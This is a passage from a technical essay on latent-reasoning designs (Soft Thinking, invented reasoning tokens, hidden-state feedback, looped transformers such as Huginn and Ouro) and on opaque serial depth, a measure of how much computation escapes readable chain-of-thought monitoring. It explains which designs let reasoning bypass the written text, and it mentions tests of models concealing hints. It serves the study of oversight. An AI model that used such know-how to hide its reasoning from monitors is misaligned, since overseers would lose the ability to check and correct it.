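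Soft Thinking feeds the model a blend of token embeddings, because the bottom layer was trained to take token embeddings as input. At each reasoning step, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software averages the embeddings of the likeliest tokens, weighted by those probabilities. If the model gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "add" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "multiply". The model still writes its answer in ordinary tokens. Because it wasn't trained on blends, it tends to repeat itself, so the software ends the reasoning once the model has been confident in its next-token predictions for many steps in a row.

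On four mathematics and science benchmarks, the method raised QwQ-32B's average score from 83.8% to 86.3% and shortened its reasoning by 11.6%. On programming, the gains were below one point for all three models tested. Zhang and colleagues reported results from the best of several settings, which probably overstates the method's gains a little.

They too claimed that their method explores several paths in parallel, and later tests contradict this as well. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025), from the Chinese company Baidu, reports that models mostly follow the most likely token in the blend and that adding randomness to the blend improves results. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced individual blends in QwQ-32B with their most likely token and found almost no change in the hidden states. Most blends already consisted almost entirely of one token. When the weight was split between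 tokens, they were often prepositions or punctuation marks.

A monitor can read the most likely token at each step of Soft Thinking and see what looks like ordinary written reasoning. Given these findings, it probably misses little. It could miss more if developers train models to use the other tokens in the blend. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) already applies reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to this kind of reasoning, though it also describes soft tokens as limited in what they can express.

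### Abstract Chain-of-Thought: invented tokens

IBM's Abstract Chain-of-Thought has a model reason in tokens that have no public meaning, so a monitor can see every token but can't look up what it means. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new tokens, with names such as TOKEN_A, to a model's vocabulary and let the model write a sequence of up to 128 of them before answering. Each of these tokens can carry at most 6 bits of information, far less than a hidden state, and the model doesn't feed any hidden state back into its bottom layer.

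The invented tokens start out as random numbers, so the model has to learn a use for them. In the first part of training, it sees a question, a written solution, a string of invented tokens and the answer. Ramji and colleagues block the answer from drawing on the written solution directly, so anything useful in the solution can reach the answer only through the invented tokens. In the second part, the training examples leave out the written solution, and the model learns to produce the tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of this, reinforcement learning rewards token strings that lead to good answers.

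With Qwen3-8B, the method came close to written reasoning that had received similar training. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it scored 90.8% with an average of 144 tokens, while written reasoning scored 92.6% with 1,671, which gives the headline figure of 11.6 times fewer tokens. It did slightly better than written reasoning at following general instructions and on questions that combine several facts. Ramji and colleagues turned off the models' built-in thinking mode for all these comparisons, so they do not show how the method compares with the long reasoning those models normally produce.

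The token counts include the answer as well as the reasoning, which matters on harder problems. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, the model used 3,438 tokens on average but could write at most 128 invented ones, so nearly all of its output must have been ordinary text in the answer, probably including much of the working. Written reasoning used 9,343 tokens and scored 25.6%, only about a point more than the model with invented tokens.

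The invented tokens carry information. Shuffling them lowered the MATH-500 score by 7.8 points, and keeping only the first 32 lowered it by 6.0. Ramji and colleagues suggest that monitors could study them as a new kind of reasoning trace. An earlier method, *Token Assorted* (2025), produces reasoning that is easier to read because it replaces only the first part of a written solution with learned tokens and leaves the rest in words.

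### Full-bandwidth transformer: a token and a hidden state together

Microsoft's version keeps the written token and adds a hidden state to it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, let the software pick a token as usual, then combine its embedding with the top layer's hidden state from the previous position. Their formula for the next input is:

(W₁ hₜ₋₁) ⊙ σ(W₂ e(xₜ))

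W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights. The function σ turns each number on the right into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token controls how much of each part gets through. These steps add less than 1% to the computation for each token.

To avoid Coconut's slow training, Wang and colleagues approximate the feedback in a few parallel passes. The first is an ordinary pass over the whole text. The second shifts the resulting hidden states one position to the right, combines them with the known tokens and runs every position again at once. The third repeats this with the better hidden states from the second. Three passes were enough for a model trained partly in this way to stay stable through 1,000 rounds of feedback, though nobody knows quite why. Three quarters of the training text needed only the ordinary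 pass, so a developer could start from a partly trained standard model.

They trained models with a billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. After further training to follow instructions, the version whose training schedule used less computation scored 71.0% on GSM8K, and a standard model trained on the same amount of text scored 68.4%. On HumanEval, a programming test, the scores were 47.2% and 44.9%. On MATH-500, the new design scored one point lower than the standard model, but two points higher when it processed the question twice. Part of the gain came from extra computation, because the new design used 28% more than the standard model in training.

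This design is harder to monitor than its readable output suggests. The model still writes a chain of thought, but each written step can come with thousands of numbers that go back to the bottom layer for further processing. Before instruction training, the models often wrote shorter reasoning when they used the feedback, but this effect weakened after they had trained on ordinary written solutions. Wang and colleagues say their design makes the chain of thought harder to monitor, and they propose tools that read the hidden states instead.

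An overseer with the model's weights would at least not have to record those hidden states. Wang and colleagues rebuilt them closely from the text alone. After three passes over four saved solutions, the model predicted the same next token at 99.88% of positions.

### Recurrent Looped Transformer: a state that never resets

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Yifan Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang of Soft Thinking) proposes carrying more of the model's internal state forward. A 48-layer encoder reads the tokens and builds a memory of them. A 48-layer decoder combines each token with its own previous output, reads from the memory and predicts the next token. Along with the token itself, the model carries forward the decoder's final hidden state and its stored attention data for recent positions. Both build up from the start of the prompt and continue through the response without a reset.

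Zhang claims "infinite temporal depth", meaning that the chain of decoder steps grows with the text while the work done on each token stays fixed. Zhang's reference training method updates the decoder token by token and can run only the encoder's work in parallel, so training still has much of the delay that Wang and colleagues avoid. Zhang writes that gains in reasoning, hardware efficiency and reinforcement learning "remain to be established", so the design is still a proposal and cannot support the premise that latent reasoning will match written reasoning.

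| Design | Published by | What passes to the next position | What was released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Meta and UC San Diego | Hidden state, no token | Paper and code |
| Soft Thinking | University of California groups, Microsoft and others | Weighted blend of token embeddings | Paper and code |
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | IBM | One of 64 invented tokens | Paper with the training recipe |
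| Full-bandwidth transformer | Microsoft, Johns Hopkins and Princeton | Written token and hidden state | Paper and code |
| Recurrent Looped Transformer | Yifan Zhang | Written token, hidden state and recent attention data | Report and online repository |

Premise 2, that outside developers openly publish latent-reasoning designs, holds for Meta's Coconut. But the design in this section with the best evidence of a gain in pretraining came partly from Microsoft, which has signed the EU code's safety chapter. Even if a norm bound every outside developer, anyone could still download Microsoft's code.

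## Reasoning by running the same layers several times

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, does more computation at each position in the text by running the hidden state through some or all of its layers several times before it predicts a token. Each pass after the first starts from the output of the previous one. Coconut and similar models instead carry a hidden state from one position to the next. *Looped Transformers*, a survey of the field by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), puts Coconut in a separate category because it adds positions to the sequence and does not reuse layers within a position.

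After the last loop, the model writes an ordinary token, and in the basic design only that token is fed back to the first layer. The text bottleneck therefore remains, and a monitor still has a chain of thought to read. But the model can do more computation between tokens, because looping can carry a result from a high layer back to a low one without the model writing it down.

Looping also avoids most of Coconut's training delay, because the model can run the first loop on every position of a training text at once, then the second loop, and so on. With four loops, the model makes four successive passes through the layers, whether the text has 100 tokens or 10,000.

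### From the Universal Transformer to language models

The idea of running the same layers repeatedly is almost as old as the transformer. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) replaced the usual stack of different layers with a single layer that runs several times, revising the hidden state at every position each time. They also added a halting mechanism that let the model stop processing easy words early and continue with harder ones.

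bAbI is a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short stories. When trained on all 20 tasks together, an ordinary transformer got 22.1% of answers wrong and the Universal Transformer with halting got 0.29% wrong. Each position held a whole sentence in this test, and the Universal Transformer ran its layer an average of 2.3 times per position for questions that depended on one fact in the story, 3.1 times for two facts and 3.8 times for three.

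Later researchers often reused layers for a different reason, to make models smaller. ALBERT, a 2019 language model, is the best-known example. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) recounts that many of these researchers also dropped the halting mechanism.

Google researchers argued in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) that many reasoning problems need a lot of depth but not many parameters. In one test, models had to add 32 three-digit numbers without writing any steps. A one-layer model never got the sum right, but the same design with its layer run 12 times was right 99.6% of the time, nearly as often as a model with 12 different layers and 12 times as many parameters.

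The pattern was less simple in language models with up to a billion parameters. A 12-layer model run twice averaged 34.3% on mathematical word problems, compared with 29.3% for a 24-layer model, but it was worse at predicting ordinary text. Looping generally helped most on reasoning tasks and least on tasks that required memorised facts.

Saunshi and colleagues also proved that a looped model can in theory reproduce a given number of written reasoning steps in the same number of loops. Le and colleagues point out that the model in the proof also has extra positions to work in, wider hidden states and more attention heads, so the proof doesn't establish that loops alone could replace a chain of thought.

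### Effective depth

Effective depth is the number of layers that a model executes for one token, counting repeats. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give the formula:

effective depth = fixed layers + (loop count × looped layers)

Ouro-2.6B, a model from ByteDance, runs all 48 of its layers four times, so its effective depth is 192 layers, twice that of GPT-3. An ordinary 48-layer model would have to generate three intermediate tokens to get through 192 layers in sequence.

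A repeated layer is not worth as much as a new one, though. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 small models that all executed the same number of layers but repeated different shares of them. They then fitted a formula for the size of the ordinary model that would predict text equally well:

equivalent parameters = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

N_once counts the parameters that the model uses once per token, N_rec counts those in the looped layers, and r is the number of loops. If φ were 1, each repeat would be worth as much as a new set of layers, and if φ were 0, repeats would add nothing. The measured value was 0.46, so four loops made the looped layers worth about 1.9 times their actual size, for four times the computation. A looped model with 410 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to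 train as an ordinary one with a billion.

These figures measure how well the models predict ordinary text, the task on which looped models do worst. Schwethelm and colleagues note that in earlier comparisons at equal computation, looped models did worse than ordinary models on factual knowledge but matched or beat them on reasoning tests.

### Huginn: a small core with a variable number of loops

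Huginn was the first large test of the idea in a modern language model. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built it at research institutes in Tübingen, the University of Maryland and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers: two entry layers, a core of four that repeats, and two exit layers. For input tokens x and r loops, it computes:

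- e = P(x)
- s₀ = random numbers
- sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r
- p = C(sᵣ)

The entry layers P turn the tokens into hidden states e. The core R starts with random numbers and, on each loop, combines its previous result with e. The exit layers C turn the final result into probabilities p for the next token. Using e in every loop keeps the input available to the core, and the random start makes the core more likely to reach a similar result from any starting point. The entry and exit layers total four and the core has four, so 32 loops give an effective depth of 4 + (32 × 4) = 132 layers.

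During training, the software picked a random number of loops for each pass. The average was about 32, but most passes used fewer and a few used many more. This taught the model to work with different numbers of loops, so that a user could choose the number later.

Training with many loops would normally take a lot of memory. To adjust a model's weights, backpropagation traces the error back through every step of the computation, which requires storing the intermediate results. Geiping and colleagues traced the error through only the last eight loops, so memory use stopped growing beyond that number. The entry layers could still learn, because their output enters each of those eight loops. However, when Schwethelm and colleagues used a similar shortcut, φ fell from 0.46 to 0.38, which means that each loop contributed less.

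The first two attempts to train the model at this scale failed. In the first, the hidden states for all the words in a text became nearly identical. In the second, the core's output did not depend on its previous result, so 32 loops worked no better than one. The third attempt succeeded after the researchers changed how the layers rescale their numbers and made smaller updates to the weights. It ran on the Frontier supercomputer, mostly in December 2024, and covered about 800 billion tokens of public data with an unusually large share of code and mathematics.

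The table gives Huginn's accuracy in percent, from the NeurIPS version of the paper by Geiping and colleagues. SciQ tests science facts, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a passage, ARC-Challenge has harder school science questions, and MMLU has exam questions in many subjects. Guessing would score about 25% on the last three.

| Loops | Layers executed | SciQ | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
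|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8 | 47.1 | 29.3 | 24.1 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 20 | 80.0 | 43.5 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| 8 | 36 | 92.1 | 58.5 | 35.2 | 25.3 |
| 16 | 68 | 93.9 | 64.7 | 37.7 | 31.3 |
| 32 | 132 | 93.5 | 65.2 | 38.2 | 31.4 |

The model needed about eight loops on SciQ and gained little on the other tests after 16. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics questions, its score rose from zero with one loop to about 42% with 32. The model also wrote out its steps on that test, so the loops helped its written reasoning rather than replacing it.

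To see how much looping contributed, the researchers trained a second model with the same parameters and data that ran its core only once. After 180 billion tokens, the second model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems and the looped model solved about 10%. But the looped model had used far more computation. The researchers estimate that training Huginn took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters.

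They therefore also list an early snapshot of OLMo 2 32B, an open model of that size, after 800 billion tokens. It scored 59.5% on MMLU, almost double Huginn's result, but only 32% on GSM8K with written steps. Huginn's extra mathematical training data may explain part of its lead on GSM8K. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that a precise comparison at equal computation is still needed, both with deeper ordinary models and with written reasoning.

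### Ouro: looping the whole model

ByteDance and its academic partners took looping much further with Ouro, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. Ouro repeats its whole stack of layers, with no separate entry or exit layers, and can make a prediction after every loop. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author, had also co-written the position paper on monitorability three months earlier.

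Ouro was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn. The researchers began with eight loops, but training became unstable, so they cut the number to four. They then continued training two versions. One kept the original 24 layers and has 1.4 billion parameters. The other has 48 layers, made by duplicating the original 24, and 2.6 billion parameters. Further training on about 8.3 million examples, mostly in mathematics and programming, produced reasoning versions of both, called Ouro-Thinking. These write a chain of thought as other reasoning models do, running four loops to produce each token.

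#### How the model decides when to stop

After each loop, a small component called an exit gate estimates the probability that the model should stop there. If the gate gives 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the chance of reaching the second loop and stopping there is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which brings the running total to 0.6. The model stops once this total reaches a threshold set by the user, so it stops after two loops if the threshold is 0.5 but goes on to a third if it is 0.7.

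Without intervention, the gate tends to learn to always use the last loop, because later loops usually predict better at first, so they receive more of the training and improve further. Zhu and colleagues countered this by rewarding the gate for spreading its probabilities across the loops. They then trained the gate separately to continue only when another loop had noticeably reduced the error. On MMLU, the resulting model scored about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops and about 67% when it always used four.

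#### How Ouro compares with larger models

Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro matches ordinary models two to three times its size on most tests. The table compares the 2.6-billion-parameter version, before its reasoning training, with two larger open models. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Test | Ouro-2.6B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU | 74.6% | 76.6% | 72.1% |
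| BBH | 80.5% | 77.7% | 78.4% |
| MATH-500 | 90.9% | 62.3% | 83.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 78.7% | 84.8% | 46.3% |

The results after reasoning training are more mixed. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking scored 76.4% on OlympiadBench, just above Qwen3-8B's 75.3%. But on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, it solved 50.3% of problems on the first try, compared with 66.7% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B also did better on graduate-level science questions, scoring 59.1% to Ouro's 52.7%.

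These models differ in their training data as well as their architecture, so the comparison can't show how much of Ouro's performance comes from looping. Ouro's late training included many questions with worked solutions, which may have helped it on MATH-500. Ouro also saves more memory than computation, because four passes through its 2.6 billion parameters take roughly as much computation per token as one pass through a 10-billion-parameter model. On the other hand, Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as Ouro. Ouro supports the argument that the norm is moot insofar as it is evidence that a looped model can compete with somewhat larger ordinary models, but those models are still far smaller than the largest commercial systems.

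Adding loops improves Ouro only up to a point. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's score on OlympiadBench rose from 19.0% with one loop to 68.6% with two and 76.4% with four, then fell to 69.2% with six and 39.3% with eight. Most of its training used four loops. Huginn, which was trained with random loop counts, levelled off rather than falling in the range shown above.

### What looping improves

Experiments on small models with artificial data suggest why looping helps reasoning more than knowledge. When Zhu and colleagues had models memorise invented biographies, looped and ordinary models both stored roughly two bits per parameter, so running the layers again did not increase the number of facts a model could store.

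They next gave models nested arithmetic problems to solve without writing any steps. On the hardest set, a two-layer model scored 7.5% when it ran once and 78.0% when it ran six times. A model with 12 different layers, which did as much computation as the two-layer model did in six runs, scored 34.8%. Looped models also needed fewer examples to learn questions that combine three facts, such as who taught the teacher of someone's instructor. This may be because the same layers can look up one fact on each loop, whereas an ordinary model has to learn that skill separately at several depths.

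A theorem in the same paper concerns graph searches like those Coconut's developers studied. If a model can join short paths into longer ones on each loop, it doubles the length it can cover each time, so four doublings are enough for a path of 16 links. Continuous thoughts that advance one link at a time would need about 16 steps. The proof assumes a simplified transformer in which, unlike in the language models themselves, every position can read every other.

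This pattern matters for monitoring because combining facts and intermediate results is the kind of work models otherwise do in writing. Looping could move part of that work out of the text without giving the model new knowledge.

### Costs and remaining obstacles

The model must finish each loop before starting the next, so every added loop takes more time. Loops also use more memory. A language model stores attention data for every earlier token to avoid repeating work, and a looped model normally stores a separate set for each loop. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) cites both the added time and the added memory as reasons why large loop counts are often impractical on devices with little memory.

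Zhu and colleagues reduced the memory Ouro uses while writing its response. The model still stores all four sets for the prompt, but it keeps only the last loop's set for the tokens it generates. This cut the memory for those tokens to a quarter. The GSM8K score stayed at 78.9%, while the MATH-500 score fell by two points. Keeping only the first loop's set lowered the GSM8K score to 18.7%, so most of the useful information evidently appears in later loops.

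However, the saving weakens the text bottleneck. In the basic design, the first loop on a new token can read only what the first loop produced for earlier tokens. If the model keeps only the last loop's data, the first loop on a new token can read results that took four loops to compute. Hidden computation can then continue from token to token, through more than 192 layers in sequence, without passing through a written word. Zhu and colleagues made this change after training, so Ouro could not have learned to exploit it, but a developer could train a model this way from the start.

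Huginn's core can similarly begin each new token with the final hidden state from the previous one instead of random numbers. Geiping and colleagues found that this saved one or two loops on average. With this option, the model passes on both a token and a hidden state, much like Microsoft's full-bandwidth transformer. Whether a looped model keeps the text bottleneck therefore depends on both its loop count and what it stores and reuses between tokens.

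Reinforcement learning, a standard way to improve reasoning models, was another obstacle. Zhu and colleagues tried it on Ouro without a clear gain. The fast software that generates practice answers was built for models in which every token takes the same path, so it did not suit early exits. Training with a fixed four loops avoided that problem but still didn't improve the results. A later method, RLTT, from Le and colleagues applies the reward to the predictions from every loop, not just the last. On MATH-500, with answers limited to 2,048 tokens, it raised Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's score to 86.0%, compared with 71.6% for a standard method. The failure of the first attempts is therefore weak evidence about looped models in general.

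### What the developers released

Huginn's developers published the paper, the final weights, the training code and the data. The model's page, *Huginn-0125*, links to eight copies saved during training, and the developers offer about 350 in total on request. They did not release a reasoning-tuned version. ByteDance and its partners published the Ouro paper and the weights of all four models, including the two Thinking versions. They trained only on open datasets and contributed code for running Ouro in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models.

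Looped transformers support premise 2, that outside developers openly publish latent-reasoning designs, at least as well as continuous thoughts do. ByteDance, an outside developer, released working models along with the method.

Developers can also make a looped model by converting an existing one. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) did this by gradually increasing the number of loops during further training. In mathematics, this gave better results than further training the original models with the same amount of computation. The group released its code and models. One published conversion of Meta's Llama, *Recurrent Llama 3.2 1B*, drops two of the model's 16 layers, loops six of the others and works with software written for Huginn. With 32 loops, its effective depth is 8 + (32 × 6) = 200 layers.

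Adjustable loop counts are especially useful to outside researchers who want to know how hidden computation affects a chain of thought. They can run one model with different loop counts, keeping the weights and the question the same so that only the depth changes. In Huginn, this takes a single setting, according to *Huginn-0125-intermediate checkpoints*. Differences between a looped model and an ordinary one are harder to interpret because they could also come from the training data or the style of writing.

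Huginn reasons too weakly for many such experiments. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang found that it rarely made meaningful use of hints and didn't reliably follow instructions to conceal them. They identified Ouro as the only open model family that combined strong reasoning with adjustable loops, and used it to test whether deeper loops make written reasoning less monitorable. Speculation that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped model had made this question more pressing.

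Even Ouro allows only a narrow range of comparisons. With two loops, it repeated itself too often on some hard tasks for the researchers to use the results. With more than four, it runs more loops than it did in most of its training. If its chain of thought changes at six or eight loops, the cause could therefore be the extra hidden computation or the unfamiliar number of loops. A reasoning model trained with random loop counts, as Huginn was, would make it easier to tell these causes apart.

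## Measuring how much reasoning can go unwritten

Effective depth is useful for comparing looped models, but it counts only the layers a model runs for one token. By that count, Coconut is no deeper than the GPT-2 model it started from, although it can chain several forward passes without writing any text. Layers also differ in how much work they do, so 60 layers in one model may not equal 60 in another.

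Opaque serial depth avoids both problems. It is the length of the longest chain of computation steps that does not pass through readable text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind based the definition on circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory.

### Counting steps in a circuit

A circuit breaks a computation down into simple operations, such as addition or multiplication, that each take at most two numbers. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so the number of steps is the length of the longest chain of operations that do. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three steps, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last two results. In general, adding n numbers takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps, where the brackets mean rounding up.

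Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer takes two steps: it multiplies the input by its weights, then applies a simple function. The second layer takes four steps: one to multiply, two to add up four products, and one to apply the function. The output takes three steps, so the depth is nine.

For a language model, the next step is to mark the readable points in the circuit, such as the prompt and every written token. The count restarts at each of these points, and the opaque serial depth is the longest stretch between them. A model that writes ordinary tokens therefore has the opaque serial depth of one forward pass, however long its chain of thought.

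The definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, so the result doesn't depend on how the software was written. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so published figures are upper bounds. The definition also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a giant table with the answer to every possible input would make any model look shallow.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what counts as readable, though the result depends heavily on it. They suggest that an overseer can either test whether the contents of a point are enough to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or look at what training optimised that point to do. Training to imitate human writing is a reason to expect readable contents, but strong pressure towards other goals weakens that reason.

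### A stricter rule for readable text

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the second suggestion into a rule. They work at Redwood Research, which published a first version in September 2026 and a revised one in November. An output counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand. This includes code and images as well as prose, and also the output of other models that meet the conditions.
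- Virtually every token the model can output got its meaning from that training, apart from markers with a fixed meaning, such as one for the end of a text.
- The developer has not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

The third condition closes the loophole of having a model translate its hidden states into long passages of text and back at every step. The text might look like reasoning but serve only as storage for the hidden states. Sheffield and colleagues also rule out any training that traces errors back through the tokens, because such training would adjust the tokens to suit the next layer rather than a human reader.

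A developer can apply these conditions before training, knowing only the architecture, the training plan and how the model will run, so the measure can help them decide whether to build the model. Redwood Research proposes it as a baseline for companies' reports on new architectures.

Coconut fails the test, as do most other designs that feed something other than an ordinary token back to the model. The invented tokens in Abstract Chain-of-Thought have no meaning from pretraining, so 128 of them in a row multiply the depth of a forward pass by 128. Microsoft's full-bandwidth transformer writes ordinary tokens, but a hidden state accompanies each one, so the computation can bypass them.

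The two groups disagree about Soft Thinking, which feeds the model blends of ordinary tokens. Sheffield and colleagues count the blends as unreadable because the model never saw such inputs in pretraining. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider them readable because they still consist of tokens and, in practice, only a few reasoning paths matter. The experiments on QwQ-32B, in which most blends were almost entirely one token, favour the second view for existing models. Sheffield and colleagues' stricter rule would fit better if developers trained a model to use the other tokens in the blend.

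The groups also count steps differently. Sheffield and colleagues let a single operation be any function of two 32-bit numbers, so several of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' steps can merge into one. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, Redwood Research counts 1,954 steps, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues found 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with an automatic calculator. The figures are therefore comparable only when they use the same method. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a company with a secret architecture report its depth as a multiple of a public model's.

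### A worked example

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give this approximation:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers the hidden state contains) and S is the text length in tokens. Most of the steps come from long sums. Each layer adds up products three times across the full width and once each across an attention head, the feed-forward units and the tokens. A typical head has 128 numbers, which take 7 steps to add up. There are usually four times as many feed-forward units as numbers in the hidden state, so adding across them takes 2 more steps than adding across the width. The remaining operations take 8 steps, and 7 + 2 + 8 gives the 17 in the formula.

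Suppose a model has 60 layers and a width of 8,192, and the text is 131,072 tokens long. Since 8,192 is 2¹³ and 131,072 is 2¹⁷, each layer takes (4 × 13) + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, and the whole model takes 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the length of the text would add only one step per layer, or 60 in total. The table applies the same figures to other designs.

| Design, with the same 60 layers | Opaque serial depth | Multiple of one pass |
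|---|---:|---:|
| Written reasoning of any length that fits | 5,160 | 1 |
| All layers run twice per token | 10,320 | 2 |
| All layers run four times per token | 20,640 | 4 |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts | 5,160,000 | 1,000 |
| Four loops, keeping only the last loop's attention data, over 1,000 tokens | about 15,500,000 | about 3,000 |

By Sheffield and colleagues' count, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Running the example model four times would give a depth above 17,000 but below twice that figure. A thousand continuous thoughts would give a depth about 300 times the open-weight maximum.

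Depth has grown slowly in ordinary transformers. Redwood Research finds that depth in open models rises with roughly the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. That number should rise with about the square root of training compute, so depth should rise with about the eighth root. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will grow by a factor of about 1.22 a year and double every three to four years. At that rate, ordinary scaling would take about seven years to match the effect of four loops and about 34 years to match 1,000 continuous thoughts.

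Mild looping thus gives developers depths that ordinary models might reach later anyway. When a model instead feeds its hidden states back without limit, the hidden computation grows for as long as the model runs. Only unlimited feedback removes the need to write out long reasoning, so anyone who argues that the norm is moot needs to specify which of the two designs developers will adopt.

The last row of the table shows how easily a looped model can cross that line. If the example model used Ouro's memory-saving option, every new token could add three loops, or 180 layers, to the longest hidden path. Sheffield and colleagues make the same point about a proposed memory-saving option for Huginn that shares attention data between loops.

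### Hard cases

Mamba is an alternative to attention that keeps a running summary of the text in a hidden state, which never turns into words, and updates it at every token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that the depth of recurrent networks in general grows with each token. Mamba's depth grows much more slowly because its updates have a simple mathematical form that lets a circuit combine them in pairs, like the numbers in a long sum. For 131,072 tokens, that takes 17 rounds of combining instead of 131,072 sequential updates. Sheffield and colleagues therefore rate Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer, even though the software usually updates the summary one token at a time.

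Redwood Research says much the same of Kimi-K3, an open model with a related kind of layer, but finds its extra depth somewhat concerning. It adds that the same depth from ordinary stacked layers would probably be worse.

Text diffusion models are harder to classify. They begin with a block of random or blank tokens and revise the whole block over several rounds. If only tokens pass from one round to the next, both definitions count each round's draft as readable, and the depth stays close to that of one pass. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that if one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next gives 7, a reader knows that the model changed its guess but not why.

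Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma also passes a list of numbers for each position from one round to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the automatic calculator to compare it with Gemma 4 26B, the ordinary model it is based on. The calculator gave 21,235 steps for Gemma 4. For DiffusionGemma, it gave 608,016 steps (28.6 times as many) if the information passed between rounds is unreadable and 23,571 (1.1 times as many) if it is readable. The higher figure assumes the maximum of 48 rounds, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

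To find out which figure was fairer, Engels and colleagues restricted the numbers passed between rounds to a blend of a few likely tokens at each position. The model's scores on mathematics, science and programming tests did not change when they kept only the eight most likely tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%. Most of the tokens above 3% were guesses at the word that ended up in that position or a nearby one. These results are good evidence for the lower figure in this model, but the researchers warn that they may not carry over to other designs, or to similar models after heavy reinforcement learning.

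Sheffield and colleagues still give DiffusionGemma a high depth, because their rule depends on how a model learned to produce its intermediate states, not on whether researchers could later decode them. They also doubt that tools for reading hidden states can fully replace written reasoning, and expect these tools to work less well on larger models. Because the rule applies before training, it cannot depend on later evidence, and in this case it probably overstates the problem.

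The depth measure can also understate how hard a model's reasoning is to monitor. If reinforcement learning turns the chain of thought into a jumble of languages and broken phrases, the tokens still count as readable because the model learned them in pretraining, so the measured depth doesn't change. Sheffield and colleagues chose this rule deliberately, since nobody can know before training whether the text will stay clear. Redwood Research considered requiring legible text but leaned against it, partly because developers might then train the reasoning to look like clean English without making it honest.

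Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave more room for judgement in such cases. They suggest replacing the reasoning with a paraphrase that keeps its ordinary meaning. If the model then does worse, it may have relied on something in the text that people can't see, although unfamiliar wording can also lower its score for harmless reasons.

Redwood Research attributes the high score of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open model, to a flaw in its own definition. Twice in each of its 61 layers, the model repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers until the rows and columns balance. This takes 100 steps each time, which adds 2 × 100 × 61 = 12,200 to the score. But the rescaling works on only 16 numbers at a time and uses no learned weights, so it could hardly contain a plan to deceive anyone.

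Redwood Research suggests that a company could explain such a case and leave those steps out, or that a better measure could give less weight to chains that involve very little computation. The first solution works only if outsiders accept the company's explanation, which is easy here but would be harder for something like Kimi-K3. These errors are small compared with the thousandfold increase from continuous thoughts, so the measure is better at detecting the loss of the text bottleneck than at ranking ordinary models.

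Depth is also a poor measure of how much a model computes in parallel. A group of agents that exchanged hidden states could do far more hidden computation than one agent, even without a longer chain of sequential steps. Redwood Research proposes separately measuring the total computation that one or more models can do before any of it passes through readable text.

### What models can do without writing

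Opaque serial depth describes how much hidden reasoning a model could do, though the model may do much less. No-CoT capability is the behavioural counterpart, and researchers measure it by making the model answer immediately, without first writing a chain of thought.

*Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) measures on a large scale how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Its main tests cover about 30 sets of problems with answers as short as one token, including arithmetic, competition mathematics, chess puzzles, sudoku and spotting sabotage in another model's work. A few further tests require longer answers, such as a computer program, also without any reasoning first. The researchers estimated how long a person would need for each problem, adjusted the models' scores for lucky guesses, and fitted an S-shaped curve to show how the chance of success falls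 as problems take people longer. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the human solving time at which its curve crosses 50%.

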